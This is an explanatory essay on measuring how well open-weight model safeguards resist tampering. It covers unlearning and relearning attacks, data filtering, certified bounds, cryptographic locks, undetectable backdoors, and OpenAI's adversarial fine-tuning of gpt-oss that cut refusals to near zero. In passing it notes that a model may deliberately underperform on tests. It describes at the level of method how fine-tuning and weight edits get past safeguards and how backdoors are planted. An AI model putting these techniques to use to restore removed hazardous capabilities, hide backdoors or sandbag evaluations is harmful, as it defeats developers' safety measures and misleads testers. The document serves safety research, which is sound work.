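Filtering training data cannot help a developer who has already trained a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested an idealized form of unlearning on a trained model by fine-tuning it to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted data. A few steps of further training still brought the capability back. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs yet need very different numbers of examples to learn the same capability.

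Lee and colleagues had more success when they trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate an unlearned model. The new network picked up the desired behaviour without the unwanted capability, because the unlearned model's outputs no longer showed that capability. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, since the network has to learn everything again. Their method, UNDO, uses less compute by adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model and training the noisy copy to imitate the original. They report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the experiments used models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps, so they do not show what happens with larger models or longer attacks.

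Knowledge localization lets the model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to weights that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of every layer for this purpose. Text labelled as belonging to the subject can change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switch those weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

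Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology in this way. For comparison, they trained one model with a narrow filter, which dropped the articles classified as biology, and another with a broad filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then attacked each model by training it on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. The narrowly filtered model needed 85 million, and the broadly filtered and localized models both needed 92 million.

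Localization did as well as the broad filter against the never-trained baseline, while RMU reached only about a seventh of that baseline. Relearning biology from the localized model took two thirds as much text as the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training run. Localization's small advantage over the narrow filter may not come from better removal, because the localized model was also slightly worse on general text. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a narrowly filtered model that was equally weak on general text, the two relearned at the same pace in the later stages.

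The method is most useful when the labels are incomplete. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. This is equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text reaching the rest of the network. The method needed around 5% more compute to reach the same general ability.

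Incomplete removal is also a problem for filters that work on whole documents, because a page about drought or a cheese recipe can contain a few sentences of medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to label individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the filter, loss masking, left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

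The attack trained each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model, using the learning rate that required the fewest steps. The table gives the number of tokens each model needed as a multiple of the number for RMU in the same experiment.

| Safeguard | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters (Rathi and Radford) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
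| Document filter | 6.5 (narrow) or 7 (broad) | 1.5 |
| Knowledge localization | 7 | – |
| Token filter, loss masking | – | 3 |
| Token filter, replacement | – | 13 |

Document filtering did much worse in the second experiment. The two experiments used different models and RMU settings, but the source of the text may also matter. Wikipedia sorts its material into articles by subject, while medicine is more scattered across the web pages that Rathi and Radford used.

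The never-trained standard depends on how strictly the baseline's training data were filtered. The model trained on filtered documents and the model trained with placeholders could both be described as never having seen medical text, yet the second needed almost nine times as many tokens to catch up. RMU falls short of the standard by a third if the first model is the baseline, and by more than 90% if the second is. A developer who claims to meet the standard therefore has to say how thoroughly the baseline's data were filtered.

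Rathi and Radford also give a much larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Their largest model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. This doesn't measure how much training relearning takes, and an attacker doesn't have to make up the whole difference, because the filtered model already has general ability from the rest of its training. As models got larger, the number of tokens needed to catch up shrank relative to pretraining compute for every safeguard they tested, and it shrank fastest for RMU.

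### The learner, the examples and where they come from

Even with a good baseline, the number of examples needed depends on how the model is trained. The filtered model passed 60% at one learning rate in the sweep but not at one-third of that rate. SpecDef could raise the number needed for ordinary training indefinitely while the weights still contained everything the attacker wanted.

Testers can reduce this problem by searching for the best settings. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths against RepNoise, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. But such a search does not cover an attacker who rewrites the weights before training. It also has to be equally thorough for the defended model and the baseline, or the comparison may only show which one the testers tuned better.

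Examples vary in how much useful information they contain. A biology paper may run to thousands of words and contain one fact that the exam tests, while an exam question states the fact and marks the right answer. Counting tokens instead of examples corrects for length but not for usefulness. Excess description length, developed by Donoway and colleagues, is a better measure because it counts the information the model absorbs. An attacker's main concern, though, is how hard the right examples are to get.

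O'Brien and colleagues accept that extra steps cost an attacker little, but they expect data to be the real obstacle. They suggest that a good training set on a hazardous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If the 3,668 exam questions in the current version of WMDP cost $200,000, 760 new ones at the same price would cost about $41,000, a similar figure. But O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

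That price applies only if the attacker has to create the data, and much of the relevant science is already public. In January 2026, researchers reported that training data can also come from the outputs of other models, including models with safeguards. The cost of obtaining examples may therefore fall even if a model needs just as many.

An attacker may not need to train the model if the missing facts fit in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using a passage that contained the answer. But fine-tuning the model and then supplying the passage defeated every combination of defences they tested.

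## What can be proved to be out of reach

The attack that defeated every combination of defences in *Deep Ignorance* proved that an attacker can break them. If it had failed, it would have shown only that one attack does not work. Approaches to measuring resistance differ most over what a developer can conclude from failed attacks. A developer who counts the steps a safeguard survives treats each failed attack as a sign of strength, but one who defines resistance by the reachable set needs a proof, or must accept an estimate instead.

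### Inner and outer bounds

Imagine three closed curves, one inside another. The innermost surrounds the models that testers have actually produced from the defended weights. The middle one is the edge of the reachable set, and nobody knows exactly where it runs. The outermost surrounds every model that no proof has yet excluded. With *I* for the inner set and *O* for the outer one,

*I* ⊆ *R*<sub>B</sub>(*w*) ⊆ *O*.

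*I* is an inner bound on the reachable set and *O* is an outer bound. The conclusion depends on where the harmful set *H* lies relative to these bounds.

| Position of the harmful set | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Overlaps the inner set | An attacker can reach a harmful model |
| Lies entirely outside the outer set | The model is resistant at this budget |
| Overlaps the outer set but not the inner one | Unknown |

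A failed attack adds a harmless model to *I* and leaves *O* unchanged. So no number of failed attacks can move a safeguard out of the last row.

A proof can shrink the outer set, but only for the procedures it covers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how narrow such a proof can be. It takes any network that answers yes or no, makes three copies and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If a change to one weight makes one copy answer differently, the other two outvote it. No single weight affects the output, so the gradient is zero for every loss and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. The set of models reachable by gradient descent therefore contains one model, whatever the data, learning rate and number of steps. But an attacker can remove two of the copies and train the third as easily as the original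 network. SpecDef has a similar weakness. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker can undo it by adding layers.

### Certifying a region of weight space

One way to get an outer bound is to calculate where training could lead. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues did this for attackers who corrupt part of a model's training data, in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Finding the exact set of possible weights is too hard in general, so they compute a larger set certain to contain it. Their program tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each weight. At each training step, it bounds the gradients that any permitted change to the data could cause and widens the ranges to match.

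The ranges can become much too wide. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* that starts at 0. At each step, an attacker chooses an answer *y* between −1 and 1, and the loss is ½(*w* − *y*)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces *w* with 0.9*w* + 0.1*y*, so *w* never exceeds 1. The method assumes the old weight and its gradient can take their worst values independently, so its upper limit after *n* steps is 1.1ⁿ − 1.

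| Steps | Highest value the attacker can reach | Upper limit from the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 116 |

If the model were harmful only above 2, no attack of this kind could succeed, but the proof would stop working at the twelfth step.

The calculation also depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 1, the attacker reaches a weight of 1 in a single step, ten times the limit in the first row. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) treat corrupted data, unlearning and privacy in one framework and add tighter but slower calculations. They state that their guarantees assume fixed starting weights, a fixed order of examples and fixed training settings, and that relaxing these assumptions takes more computation and loosens the bounds. Someone who downloads a model chooses the order of examples and the training settings,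 but not the starting weights.

Other certificates don't require knowing the training algorithm. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) looks for a region *T* around the current weights in which every model meets a requirement, such as a maximum error rate on an earlier task. It searches for the largest such region among simple shapes, such as boxes that give each weight its own range. The guarantee holds for any model in *T*, whatever data or algorithm produced it. If an update falls outside *T*, a developer can move it to a nearby point inside. In tests that included image recognition and hate-speech detection, this prevented forgetting at least as well as the usual methods, which offer no guarantee.

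An attacker has no reason to stay inside *T*, so *T* is an outer bound only if a developer also proves that nobody can leave it within the budget. Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so a box that lets each weight move by 0.001 covers roughly 100 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁵ but only 10 steps at 10⁻⁴. The box offers no protection against an attacker who swaps in a layer from another model. Boxes are also likely to be small for large networks. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the same method to reinforcement learning, notes that interval calculations become looser with each layer, which limits the size of the certified region.

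Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, came closest to limiting what an unknown attacker can learn, although they were protecting data and not a model. They alter images before publication so that a classifier trained on them does badly on ordinary images. To bound how well such a classifier could do, they train one themselves, add random noise to its weights many times and record the accuracy of each noisy copy. Let *σ* be the spread of the noise in each weight. If the centre of the noise moves by a distance of up to *η*, at least a share *q* of the copies around the new centre have an accuracy no higher than the *q̄* quantile around the old one, where

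*q̄* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) + *η*/*σ*)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *q* = 90% and *η* = *σ*, the tester reads off the 98.9th percentile. For *η* = 3*σ* it is the 99.999th, which takes more than 100,000 noisy copies to estimate. Even that is a small move. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise itself typically has a length of about 3,300*σ*.

This guarantee covers most models drawn at random around a given centre, but an attacker picks a particular model. To illustrate the danger, Wang and colleagues took a classifier trained on an earlier kind of altered image and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the original training images, allowing only small changes to the weights. Its accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%. They acknowledge that their certificate covers only attackers whose trained weights fall inside the certified set.

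### Proving that the information is absent

A developer could instead try to prove that the weights lack something the attacker needs. Suppose the harmful task is to give the birthdays of 100 invented people, each chosen at random from four dates. The answers contain 200 bits. If the weights are independent of the answers and an attacker brings in *b* bits about them, the chance of getting all 100 right is at most

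2<sup>*b* − 200</sup>.

There are only 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible messages of *b* bits. Each message leads to one set of guesses, which is right with probability 2<sup>−200</sup>, so an attacker with 50 bits succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>−150</sup>, whatever the procedure and however fast the computer.

Real hazardous knowledge is not random, however. An attacker may be able to work out some of it from the ordinary biology the model retains, and can find much of the rest in published papers. The bound also limits only information, not how quickly a model can learn it. The model that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues built without the harmful answers still learned them in one step.

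Proving that the weights lack the information is also difficult. The best-developed tool is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the result, usually by adding noise. Sosnin and colleagues give the standard definition, which has a useful consequence for tampering. Let *w* be weights trained with one hazardous document and *w*<sub>never</sub> weights trained without it. For every attack *a* that starts from the weights alone,

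Pr[*a*(*w*) ∈ *H*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> Pr[*a*(*w*<sub>never</sub>) ∈ *H*] + *δ*,

where *ε* and *δ* are small numbers that the developer sets before training. The inequality covers every procedure at once, including ones that nobody has invented. With *ε* = 0.1, the document can raise an attacker's chance of success by a factor of at most 1.11, apart from the small *δ*.

But a hazardous subject is never confined to one document. For *k* documents the factor becomes *e*<sup>*kε*</sup>, which is about 10⁴³ for 1,000 documents, so the guarantee is useless. A much smaller *ε* would make it useful again but requires more noise, and Sosnin and colleagues note that private training already tends to reduce performance too much to be a practical way to unlearn.

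Inspecting the finished weights cannot replace such a proof in general. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for two simple kinds of network, a trainer can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and training data. Their result assumes that certain standard problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Evidence that something is absent from a model therefore has to come from how the developer made it. Filtering the training data provides some evidence, but filters miss relevant text.

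### A capability behind a 256-bit key

Cryptography suggests a different kind of outer bound, in which the harmful capability is present in the published file but takes too much computation to extract. Goldwasser and colleagues studied a hidden behaviour close to this. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to build a model that approves loans. The company adds a circuit that checks whether part of an application is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the signature is valid, the company's chosen decision replaces the model's. Someone with all the weights but no key cannot feasibly find an application that triggers the circuit, and seeing many signed applications does not help in signing another.

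That protects the trigger but not the behaviour. An attacker who can edit the weights does not need a signature, because he can fix the selector open. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes an even weaker mechanism, a network that compares part of its input with a stored password, which anyone who reads the weights can learn. The paper proves that indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that its workings are hard to understand, could hide such a mechanism in a neural network, but it calls its constructions purely theoretical.

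A lock that withstands editing has to encrypt the capability itself. Suppose a developer trains a model without a harmful capability and then teaches it the capability through an adapter, a set of changes to one million weights, none larger than 0.001. The developer encrypts the adapter with a random 256-bit key and publishes the encrypted adapter alongside the model. For someone who has the key, the harmful model is very close to the published one by every measure that excludes the search for the key. The L2 distance between the two models is at most 1, and reaching the harmful one takes a short decryption program, the 256-bit key and no training examples.

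Without the key, an attacker has to guess. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, so finding the right one takes about 2<sup>255</sup> tries on average, or 6 × 10<sup>76</sup>. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 10<sup>51</sup> years. This assumes that the cipher has no flaw that allows a faster attack. Cryptographers believe this is true of the standard ciphers but have not proved it.

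Training does not speed up the search for the key. An ordinary attack makes progress because a slightly better model gets a slightly lower loss. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit gives output as meaningless as a key with a hundred wrong bits, so the attacker can't tell from a failed guess whether it was close.

The guarantee has the same form as the one from differential privacy. Let *w*<sub>lock</sub> be the published file and *w*<sub>rand</sub> the same file with random numbers in place of the encrypted adapter. If the cipher is secure and testing a model for harm is feasible, every feasible attack satisfies

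Pr[*a*(*w*<sub>lock</sub>) ∈ *H*] ≤ Pr[*a*(*w*<sub>rand</sub>) ∈ *H*] + *ν*,

where *ν* is too small to matter. The locked copy gives an attacker almost nothing, but the lock does not make it harder to teach the model the capability from scratch.

### Time-bounded description length

The lock shows why a definition of resistance has to include compute. With unlimited time, an attacker could try every key and test each result, so the capability would count as reachable. The simplest way to add a time limit to description length is to count only programs that finish soon enough:

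*K*<sup>*t*</sup>(*H* | *w*) = min { len(*P*) : *P*(*w*) ∈ *H* within *t* steps }.

This is time-bounded description length. The time limit *t* excludes programs that search through every possible setting of the weights. For the lock, *t* also determines how many bits of the key a program must contain. The table leaves out the code that all the programs share.

| Key bits in the program | Tries needed, at most | Key bits + log₂(tries) |
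|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 200 | 2<sup>56</sup> | 256 |
| 128 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 256 |
| 0 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 256 |

Each bit the attacker learns halves the work. An attacker who had learned 200 bits and could test a billion keys per second would finish in at most 2.3 years. The last column is a version of the computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The lock's value on this measure is the same however the attacker divides the effort between information and compute.

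A time limit alone does not rule out a fast program that contains all 256 bits of the key, but finding that program is hard. Morris and colleagues found their 208-bit change for mathematics in at most 90,000 attempts because the rewards guided the search. The key is not much longer, but finding it takes about 10<sup>72</sup> times as many attempts.

The attacker's budget therefore has to include the work of finding the program as well as running it.

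### Why a lock is rarely useful

A developer who wants to remove a capability has no reason to publish an encrypted copy of it. Deleting the adapter protects at least as well and leaves no key to steal. If a key leaks, the developer cannot re-encrypt the copies that people have already downloaded.

A lock makes more sense if the developer wants some people to have the capability, such as vetted vaccine researchers. But the developer could send them the adapter privately and leave it out of the public file. Either way, one recipient could publish the unlocked model.

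The method also requires a capability that the developer can separate cleanly from the rest of the model. If the open weights already contain most of the relevant biology, encrypting an adapter hides only what the adapter adds. Most developers want to remove a capability that is already spread through weights users need, or keep it from coming back, and a lock doesn't solve that problem.

Locks matter more as a warning to testers. A dishonest developer could hide a capability that no amount of fine-tuning would reveal, then give a buyer the key. Failing to bring out a capability therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks it, especially if the tester has reason to distrust whoever trained the model.

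### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

Since none of the three routes yet gives a useful outer bound for a large language model, developers have to estimate one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

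A further stage of training was enough to cut the refusal rate to near zero while keeping the model's general abilities. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

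| Area | Result after the attack |
|---|---|
| Biology, four main tests | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on the others |
| Biology, external tests | About equal to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity, professional competition problems | Slightly better than before the attack, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
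| Cybersecurity, simulated networks | No successes without hints |

In biology, much of the gain came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had never refused the test problems. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor management of time and tools. Other methods, including training on successful solutions and choosing among several attempts, added no more than four percentage points. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws but would be conspicuous on a live system.

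According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the attacked model did not reach the High level in either area. The comparison with o3 contributed to the decision to publish.

The study showed that an attacker with a large budget can reach certain models. The claim that nothing much worse is reachable extrapolates from a strong attempt. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the attempt may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. They had some evidence that doing so would add little, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same reduction in biology data. But the two models were trained differently, so their similar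 scores do not show what the missing documents would have added.

The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. The team attacked only gpt-oss and tested the others as published, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This makes releasing gpt-oss look riskier relative to the alternatives than it was.

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

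### When a strong attempt bounds the risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains when an attempt to elicit a model's capabilities is good enough. The testers stand in for the attackers, so their estimate holds if they are at least as capable as those attackers. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model.

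The argument fails when the testers have to represent everyone who will ever work on the model. Research methods improve, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can imitate the whole machine-learning community. Redwood suggests forecasting the improvements or repeating the tests as methods advance. If repeated tests show that the risk has grown, a developer can restrict access to a closed model but not to published weights, so for published weights the forecast has to be right before release.

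Training can also fail to bring out an ability for reasons unrelated to secrecy. A model may do a task best in a way no human would, so training it to copy human solutions makes it worse. There may be too few examples, or the model may deliberately do badly on the test. A developer who relies on a failed attempt as evidence has to argue that none of these things happened and that the testers were skilled.

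### AI assistance and falling costs

AI agents weaken the comparison between testers and attackers because they narrow the gap in skill. The cost of an attack has at least three parts:

total cost = computing + labour + data.

The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 processor-hours, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour. Suppose a specialist paid $100 an hour needs two weeks to prepare the data and find settings that work. Labour then adds $8,000, bringing the total to $8,100. If an AI agent can do the same work for $300, the total falls to $400, but the safeguard's resistance measured in steps or processor time stays the same.

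Computing is getting cheaper too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Hardware progress alone makes the same attack 2.7 times cheaper in three years. To keep an attack's computing cost above $10,000 for that long, a safeguard would have to make it about $27,000 today.

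If both trends continue, costs will fall 74-fold in three years, and the same safeguard would have to impose a cost of about $740,000. That figure is uncertain because the threefold gain mostly applies to training new models. It lowers the cost of attacking an existing model only if attack methods improve at a similar pace. But it does make training a new model cheaper, which limits how much protection any safeguard can provide. At the combined rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years, so an attacker might simply train another.

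### A report of costs at each level of harm

Casper and colleagues point out that testers measure tampering in tokens, steps, compute and effort, with no agreed standard. A developer could report all four. For each level of harmful performance *s*, the report would give *C*(*s*), the least tampering, in each measure, that any known attack needs to reach that level while leaving the model usable. The numbers below are invented to show what such a report might look like for one defended model.

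| WMDP biology score | Computing, final run | Examples | Information supplied | Search, including failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $5 | 50 | 25,000 bits | 4 runs, $20, one hour of work |
| 50% | $30 | 400 | 130,000 bits | 20 runs, $500, one day |
| 60% | $200 | 3,000 | 920,000 bits | 60 runs, $9,000, two weeks |
| 70% | Not reached | – | – | 200 runs, $50,000, two months |

The first attacker to reach 60% spends $9,000 and two weeks on the whole search. A second attacker who obtains the data and settings pays $200. Everyone else can download the finished model if either attacker shares it. A single figure for the cost of an attack would not show which of these people it applies to.

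Some levels would need more than one row because an attacker can use less of one part of the budget by using more of another. One attack might reach 60% with 3,000 examples and a short run, and another with 300 examples and far more computing. The report should also include whether people or AI agents did the searching, since agents may soon make two weeks of a specialist's work cost much less.

Every cost in the table is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest possible attack. In the last row, testers spent $50,000 and failed to reach 70%, but another attack could still reach it for $100. If someone proved an outer bound, the report could add a lower limit beside each cost, and the gap between the two would show how much remains unknown. The lower limit for most safeguards is currently close to zero.
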